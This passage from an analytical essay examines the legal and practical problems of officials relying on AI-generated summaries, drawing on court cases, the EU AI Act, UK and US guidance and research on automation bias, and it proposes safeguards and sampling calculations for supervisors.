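The government could argue that the High Court's test is about the quality of a summary, not who wrote it. If the model's summary was accurate and included everything essential, McQueen would be no worse off than with one written by an official. The five judges also described a departmental summary as one of several ways a minister might learn what someone had written. Jagot and Beech-Jones held that an official who prepares a summary is not exercising any of the minister's power, and the same reasoning applies to a model.

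McQueen could reply that the judges allowed ministers to rely on summaries because of the department's knowledge and experience, which an unchecked AI summary doesn't draw on. A visa official who has read hundreds of files knows why a parole board's finding matters. A model might well include the finding too, but nobody in the department would have considered whether the summary covered the right points.

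Boughey does not discuss AI, but her article supports this reply. She argues that the rule is based on the assumption that ministers get advice from expert and impartial public servants. She worries that this is becoming less true, citing among other inquiries the Royal Commission on Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly calculated welfare recipients' debts. The commission found that public servants had failed to give ministers frank advice. AI advice can also be biased, even though a model has no career to advance, because whoever writes the prompt can steer the answer. A member of DOGE did this by asking ChatGPT whether grants related "at all" to diversity.

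The government's argument fits the High Court's wording, while McQueen's fits its reasons. A court could follow both the wording and the reasons by accepting an AI summary only if an official who knows the subject has checked it against the file. If the court applied the wording alone, a minister who gambled on an untested tool would, oddly, have decided lawfully if the summary happened to be good.

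### Delegation and fettered discretion

Two older rules could also matter. Officials must not hand a power to someone else without legal authority (improper delegation), or apply a policy so rigidly that it prevents them from really considering the case (fettering a discretion).

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials who rely uncritically on algorithms are probably breaking these rules, which would make automation bias a legal problem as well as a psychological one. But they found that it had not been a major legal concern in any of the six countries they examined, so their argument is more a prediction than a description of what courts do.

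They were also writing about tools that help to make decisions, whereas a summary without a recommendation leaves more of the decision to the minister. But Hawke received draft reasons for refusal along with his summary, and a language model could write both. The High Court allows a minister to adopt draft reasons only if they are the minister's actual reasons for the decision. A minister who signs a model's reasons without thinking about them would be close to the rubber-stamping that McQueen alleged but could not prove.

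As a remedy, Zerilli and colleagues recommend effectively barring staff from interfering with a machine's output where the machine is clearly better at that part of a task. This may make a calculation more accurate. But if a department stopped ministers from questioning a summary, it would greatly strengthen the case that their discretion had been unlawfully fettered.

British ministers can usually act through their officials, but Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers in a lecture, *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), against assuming that this extends to automated systems. He thought delegation might not be a significant issue where a person makes the decision and uses AI only as an aid. Such use could be lawful if that person exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has considered all the relevant data. A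 minister who has read only an unchecked summary has the authority, but would struggle to show that they had considered all the relevant data. The lecture is not a ruling, and Jagot and Beech-Jones expressly did not base their conclusion on the rule that lets officials act for ministers.

### The barristers' opinion on asylum summaries

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by three barristers dated February 22, 2026, applies English public law to the Home Office's asylum tool. The barristers wrote it for Open Rights Group, which wants the tool suspended, but some of their conclusions help the Home Office. In a footnote, they say that caseworkers do not appear to be delegating their decisions or fettering their discretion, because they use the summaries as an aid. They also conclude that missing evidence is not a problem if a caseworker properly considers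 all the source material as well.

But if the caseworker relies on the summary instead of the transcript, and the summary leaves out something relevant, the caseworker may have failed to consider evidence that the law requires them to consider. The barristers add that it is not enough for the AI tool to have taken the evidence into account. The Home Office could not defend a decision by saying that the whole transcript had gone into the model.

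They also think the Home Office has a heightened duty to make inquiries before it adopts such a tool. It should measure how often the summaries are inaccurate, assess whether they make decisions worse, and keep monitoring them. A department could breach this duty by failing to test a tool, even if the tool happened to work well.

The opinion is slightly dated. The barristers relied on the pilot's 9 percent error rate because the later checks on 203 summaries had not yet taken place. They also complained that they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material. Two months later, the minister told Parliament that caseworkers had to read all the evidence.

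McQueen probably would not help the Home Office if a caseworker ignored that instruction. The law lets ministers rely on summaries partly because they have so much else to do, but assessing the evidence is a caseworker's main job. English courts also examine asylum decisions especially closely. According to the barristers, a caseworker's reasons should show that they have properly considered every factor that might favour the claimant. A police visit to a claimant's sister to ask where the claimant was would very likely be one of those factors.

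The High Court in McQueen required a full account of the essential content. Passing the Home Office's own checks would not show that a summary meets this standard, because a summary can pass while omitting some of the interview's most important facts.

### A tax judge's AI summaries

In August 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a case. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes his decision as apparently the first published UK judicial decision of its kind. The dispute involved 11 appeals and about £15 million in capital gains tax, but McNall had to decide only which documents the tax authority, HMRC, should hand over.

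He explains his approach at the end of the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat through the judges' private system, treated the summaries as a first draft, and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that the judgment "has been entirely mine". He thought the application suited this method because the arguments were all in writing and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

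This is a sensible model for using AI summaries, but it does not support relying on unchecked ones. McNall does not explain how he checked them, and a summary can be accurate and still omit something. He does list the five written submissions he considered, along with their enclosures. If he had missed an argument, the side that made it would have had good reason to notice when it read his decision, and could have sought permission to appeal. Nobody had challenged his use of AI, so his remarks describe one judge's practice and do not decide whether it is lawful.

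### Finding the omission and explaining it

McQueen's lawyers could compare the department's summary with the file because they had both. Asylum claimants in Britain do not see their summaries, and the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI. If British courts followed Jagot and Beech-Jones, a claimant would have to identify what the summary left out. Peko-Wallsend's protection against omissions is of little use to a claimant who does not know that a summary exists. The barristers think that claimants have a right to know how the Home Office uses AI in their cases and to see the output, and that withholding this information is likely to be unlawful.

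Even finding out whether an agency used AI can take a long time. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, noticed that HMRC's rejection letters were very alike and suspected that it was using AI to reject claims. He filed a freedom of information request in December 2023. HMRC at first said it held relevant information but would not release it, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It also refused to confirm or deny that it had used AI, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters. A tribunal overruled HMRC in 2025 (Craggs, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, 2025). Elsbury had by then spent well over a year trying to find out whether HMRC used AI, and even a yes would not have shown him what any summary had left out.

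Courts can decide who is legally responsible. Under Peko-Wallsend, the minister's decision is invalid if the department omits a material fact, and the American judge in the humanities grants case refused to let the government blame ChatGPT. But an accountability gap can remain if the responsible person cannot explain the decision. Hawke could have asked whoever wrote his summary why it left out the letter to the parole board. If a model had written the summary and nobody had checked it, no official could have answered without first reading the file, and an explanation put together then might not satisfy a court. Sales thinks judges should be especially careful with reasons officials give after the event if they cannot themselves explain why the system reached its result.

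## Safeguards that keep supervisors in touch with the source

Courts can decide who is responsible when a summary leaves out a fact, but only after the omission has caused harm. Governments have also written rules meant to make officials notice omissions before then, and offices can adopt their own working methods. Most of the rules rely on a human in the loop, a person who makes the final decision, but they are much vaguer about how much of the source document that person should read.

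### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include listed uses in areas such as policing, asylum and employment. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

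They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The article singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for people's decisions, and a summary gives a supervisor such information.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), providers only have to enable awareness of automation bias. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, teaching students about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A supervisor who knows about the bias still can't tell from a summary that it left out a page of the report.

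Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. A similar rule for summaries would catch more mistakes, but the summaries would save no time because two people would have to read every report.

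The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows that they now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay partly due to late technical standards for compliance. Public authorities may have until August 2, 2030 for systems they already use, but the Commission gave that date in May, before the amendment was final.

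### When a summary becomes an evaluation of a worker

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly, to include evaluating the quality of someone's work, even if the evaluation does not affect pay or hours. Keeping a human in the loop does not affect whether a use is on the list. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind courts.

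A system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files. The Commission would not extend the exemption to a tool that evaluates the case, and it takes a similar view of tools that sort material into "useful" and "less useful". A summary that leaves something out does some of that sorting, which could weaken a provider's argument that summarizing is only preparatory. The exemption also does not cover profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate how someone performs at work.

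The rules that apply could therefore depend on why the head of inspections asks for the page. Her use is probably not on the list if she wants to know whether the care home is safe, but it probably is if her office regularly uses such pages to judge its inspectors.

The rules may apply to an office that bought a general chatbot as well as to the vendor. If a vendor presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the product as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests they are allowed. If the vendor did exclude them and the office adopts the chatbot for appraisals anyway, the office may take on the provider's duties. The consequences are less clear when one manager pastes in a single report, because the draft describes monitoring and evaluation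 as systematic.

The draft also allows a more useful kind of tool, since it does not treat software as high-risk if it supports workers in their tasks without pressing them to produce more and flags problems only to the worker. An AI tool could privately alert the inspector that his finding on night staffing is based on the manager's rotas, and he could return one night to check before submitting the report. If the same alert went to his supervisor, it would start to look like an evaluation.

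### British and American guidance

The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025) is written for the whole British public sector, and ministries can consult it whether or not a use is high-risk. It lists summarising large amounts of information as one use of generative AI for officials, and warns that language models can produce plausible falsehoods. Under its fourth principle, meaningful human control, people should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced, teams should test a tool fully before using it and check it regularly afterwards, and users should be able to report problems.

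The UK Government issued a shorter version of the principles as posters, which tell officials that they must verify AI outputs. Neither version specifies what verification involves. A manager could check every sentence of a summary against the report, reasonably believe that she had complied, and still miss something the summary left out.

Under US federal guidance, the safeguards an AI system needs depend on how officials use its output. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI and requires agencies to stop using a system if they cannot manage its risks properly. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as health, safety or someone's access to a job. OMB presumes that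 AI used for promotion, dismissal or performance management is high-impact, but an agency can rebut this in writing.

In August, the government's personnel chief explained when an AI summary of a job application counts as a "principal basis" for a decision (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). The summary generally does not count if the deciding official reviews the application itself and bases the decision on it. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the underlying record, the summary is a principal basis, whatever the written procedure says. The memo covers only hiring and cannot override OMB's rules, but the reasoning fits a supervisor who signs off on a report based on its summary.

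Kupor opens his memo by warning that agencies may be harming recruitment by not using AI, but he asks for more contact with the source than the British principles or Article 14 do. One of his conditions is that the official would reach the same result from the source documents, which the official can't know without reading them.

The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat a manager who uses a general chatbot to summarise a report.

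| Rules | To learn about the care home | To judge the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk if the office does it regularly |
| UK playbook | Guidance applies | Guidance applies |
| US federal guidance | High-impact if the summary is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects safety | Presumed high-impact |

In the United States, an AI use can fall outside the high-impact category if officials read the report, though in Europe reading it would not change how the law classifies the tool. US agencies therefore have a good reason to make officials read the report, but also an incentive to record that they did even when they didn't.

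### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks most such rules are based on a mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. The documents included Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition if "meaningful human review" follows.

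He first cites research on how people work with algorithms to argue that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He then argues that the policies do harm because they look like protection. A government can adopt a tool it would otherwise have trouble defending by saying that a person checks every result. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person.

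The British asylum tool fits the pattern fairly well, since the minister, when asked about faulty summaries, cited the rule that caseworkers read all the evidence. The last part of Green's argument is about low-level staff who take the blame for a system they did not choose, and it fits supervisors less well. The head of inspections was accountable for the report she approved in any case, but she may not have chosen the tool or the ten minutes her office allows for each report.

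Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. He does not want to remove people and let algorithms decide. The justification would be public, and the agency could use the tool only after it passed a democratic review. For a summarising tool, the agency would need to show that supervisors who use it judge reports at least as well as those who don't. The Home Office's pilot would not have been enough, because specialists removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them, so it did not test whether caseworkers would notice the faults.

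One reply to Green is that people are worse at some kinds of oversight than others. The West Point cadets, who could see the aircraft themselves, resisted most wrong advice, which is better than one would expect from his argument.

Legislators have closed part of the loophole he describes. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person can take a decision outside the restriction. But under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. This rule addresses his worry about how governments justify risky tools, but not his doubt that people can oversee them effectively.

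Many summaries never go through an approval process. An agency can review a tool it buys for one kind of decision, but it cannot easily review every use of a chatbot that all its staff already have, and a slow review might push more of them towards unofficial chatbots. Green's proposal is convincing for something like the asylum tool, but it is much less workable for a manager with a 40-page report to read before an afternoon meeting, who needs habits that don't require anyone's approval.

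### Forming a view before reading the summary

A supervisor could form her own view before reading the AI's summary. The cadets answered before seeing the advice, and they resisted wrong advice better than Skitka's students, who often saw the monitor's instruction first. But the tasks and participants differed too much for the comparison to show how much the order mattered.

In the Milan experiment, however, people scored highest on the test when they saw the summary before the article. All of them read the article, so the result supports starting with the summary only if the supervisor then reads the report.

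Although the head of inspections can't form a view of a report she hasn't opened, she can decide what she needs to know from it. Before asking for the summary, she might write down four questions she would ask about any care home, including who visited at night. If the summary doesn't answer that question, she can see that the information is missing, which she might not have noticed otherwise. This takes two minutes and deals with some omissions, which is more than most safeguards do. It can't help with a problem she didn't think to ask about, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

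### Links to the source

Many summarising tools can attach a reference to each sentence, as the barring service's tool does. When AI screens job applications, Kupor requires that the output identify the specific documents behind each determination and that the official be able to open them. The summaries in the asylum pilot had no references, and caseworkers complained that this reduced the time they saved.

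Links make it much quicker to check for inventions and distortions. At a minute per sentence, the head of inspections could check a 20-sentence page in 20 minutes. She would find that "night staffing is adequate" links to a sentence about rotas. But she has to click, and the cockpit students often failed even to glance at a gauge. Links could even make matters worse if readers assume from a row of references that somebody has already checked them. An agency could use its logs to find out how often people open the links.

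A link starts from a sentence in the summary, so it cannot lead to something the summary omits. A tool could also show which pages of the report the summary never refers to. If these included pages 28 to 34, the head of inspections could turn to them first. Some of the unreferenced pages would be appendices of no interest, and a page with one reference could still contain a warning that the summary omits. The idea is untested, but it would be easy to build into a tool that already produces links.

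### Chosen sections and questions to the author

An office could let supervisors use summaries on condition that they always read certain parts of the report themselves, most obviously the method, the limitations and any disagreement within the team. The methodology appendix of the San Diego hospital report, for example, included the fact that a hospital liaison had chosen which employees the inspectors interviewed. Reading five pages out of 40 is a reasonable requirement for someone who has to sign the report.

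The office should decide in advance which sections supervisors read for each type of report. If the AI chooses the sections, they may have the same gaps as its summary, and if the author chooses, he may leave out his weakest pages. The rule also depends on authors putting their caveats where supervisors will look. The care home inspector put his caveat on page 31, among the findings, so a supervisor who read only the method section would have missed it. He would need a template with a heading such as "What I did not check".

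No study has directly tested required reading, and there is some reason to doubt that it would work. Instructions to verify made no significant difference to Skitka's student participants. A supervisor is more likely to read five named pages than to follow a general order to be careful, but someone would have to check whether she reads them.

A supervisor who talks to the author can learn what a summary leaves out, because the author knows the report and often knows things that it omits. Asking "What are you least sure of?" would probably have brought up the night visits quickly. Asking who had found the West Ham match, and how, could have saved a chief constable a lot of trouble. The method fails if the author used a chatbot and does not understand the report either, though the supervisor would then learn that.

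Report authors can also mislead a supervisor who questions them, because an inspector has a reason to describe his own work favourably and may misremember it. The Birmingham chief inspector's account of his online meeting, for example, could not settle what the Dutch police had told him. Supervisors' questions work best when staff can answer them by citing a page number.

The supervisor could also send the AI summary to the inspector before relying on it. He would notice a missing caveat faster than anyone else, just as an asylum claimant would notice a missing police visit. She would also learn from his corrections how good the tool is. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed that kind of feedback to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. Those experiments did not involve summaries or their authors, so this use of feedback is a proposal. Inspectors might also use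 the chance to make their reports sound better, so she should keep both versions.

### Records of what the supervisor read

A sign-off usually records that a supervisor approved a document, but not what she read first. Australia's immigration minister, for example, signed a statement that he had considered documents he had not read. A supervisor can just as easily tick a box marked "I have read the report" without having read it.

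A better form would let the supervisor state honestly what she relied on, such as "summary, pages 1 to 5 and page 31, and a call to the inspector". That much checking would be adequate for many reports, and a committee could later judge whether it was adequate for a particular one. Supervisors would have to be free to write "summary only" without getting into trouble, or nobody would write it.

Kupor asks for something similar when AI assesses job candidates. The selecting official must record an independent conclusion in the file, and the rationale must cite the specific material it rests on. If the official restates the AI's reasons without checking them against the application, the agency should treat the AI as a principal basis for the decision. This is a good test because an auditor can apply it years later, but an official can cheat by having a chatbot rephrase its own rationale and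 add page numbers.

Software could record how long a supervisor had the report open. Ninety seconds on 40 pages would suggest that she hadn't read it, but she could also leave it open for an hour without reading it. It is uncertain whether such a record would change behaviour. In the accountability experiments, telling people that they would have to answer for their performance helped students but not professional pilots. A record that lists pages is more specific than what the pilots were told, but nobody has tested whether that helps.

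### An illustration: better tools and fewer checks

Suppose 5 percent of summaries contain a serious error. The supervisor opens the source for 10 percent of them, chosen without knowing which are faulty, and spots 80 percent of the errors in those she opens. The share of all summaries that carry an uncaught error is

0.05 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.046, or 4.6 percent.

The office then gets a better tool that makes serious errors in only 1 percent of summaries. The supervisor notices that it is good and opens only 2 percent of the sources:

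0.01 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.80) = 0.00984, or about 0.98 percent.

| Per 10,000 summaries | Old tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 500 | 100 |
| Sources opened | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 1.6 |
| Errors not caught | 460 | 98.4 |

The supervisor now catches less than 2 percent of the errors, down from 8 percent, but the public is still far better off, almost entirely because of the tool. If she had kept opening 10 percent of the sources, she would have caught eight errors instead of 1.6, but she would have had to read 800 more reports, or 125 for each extra error. That could be worthwhile if the errors concern children at risk, but clearly not if they concern the minutes of a staff meeting.

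These percentages are assumptions, and 80 percent is high for omissions, which take a full reading to find. She could also do better than picking at random by opening the sources for the summaries that have the highest stakes or look strangest, although a summary with an omission often looks normal.

A supervisor who rarely opens the full reports also can't tell whether the tool is reliable. Suppose she reads 500 summaries a year and opens ten of the reports. At a 1 percent error rate, she would catch an error about once every 12 years. If an update raised the rate to 5 percent without her knowing, she would catch one about every two and a half years, and would probably change jobs before she noticed the difference.

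### How large a dip sample has to be

An office can pool checks that no supervisor could do alone. It takes a random dip sample of summaries, and somebody compares each with its full source. If a share *p* of summaries is faulty, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The office needs to check about 59 summaries to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty one if 5 percent are faulty, and 299 if 1 percent are. Both figures assume the checkers recognise every fault. If they recognise only 80 percent, the numbers rise to 74 and 373.

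A head of inspections who fully checked one summary a month would need almost five years to complete 59 checks and about 25 years to complete 299. A department with 60 supervisors could complete 59 in a month if each did one. The fewer errors a tool makes, the more checks it takes to find one, so a small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the tool is reliable. If the barring service had found no faults in its trial of about 140 real cases, it could have been 95 percent confident only that the error rate was below roughly 2 percent.

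A supervisor who finds one faulty summary still doesn't know how common such summaries are, and a sample drawn before a model update may not represent the summaries produced after it. Where an AI tool helps to reject people, supervisors should check some of the rejections. Kupor asks agencies to pay particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant from consideration.

Besides testing the tool with random samples, an office could test its supervisors by planting known errors in summaries of closed cases, much as the Milan experiment did with its articles, and counting how many supervisors notice. The results would be rough for any one person, since a supervisor who caught 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. Across a department, they would give a fair idea of whether human review was working, which is the evidence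 Green wants before an agency relies on that review.

A summary can mislead the people who check a dip sample as easily as it can mislead the supervisor. A checker who reads the summary first will tend to look for its sentences in the report and find them. Checkers should instead read the report first, list the points a supervisor would need, and then see which of them are in the summary. This is slow, and two careful checkers will sometimes disagree about what belongs on the list. The head of inspections can then read the report and decide.
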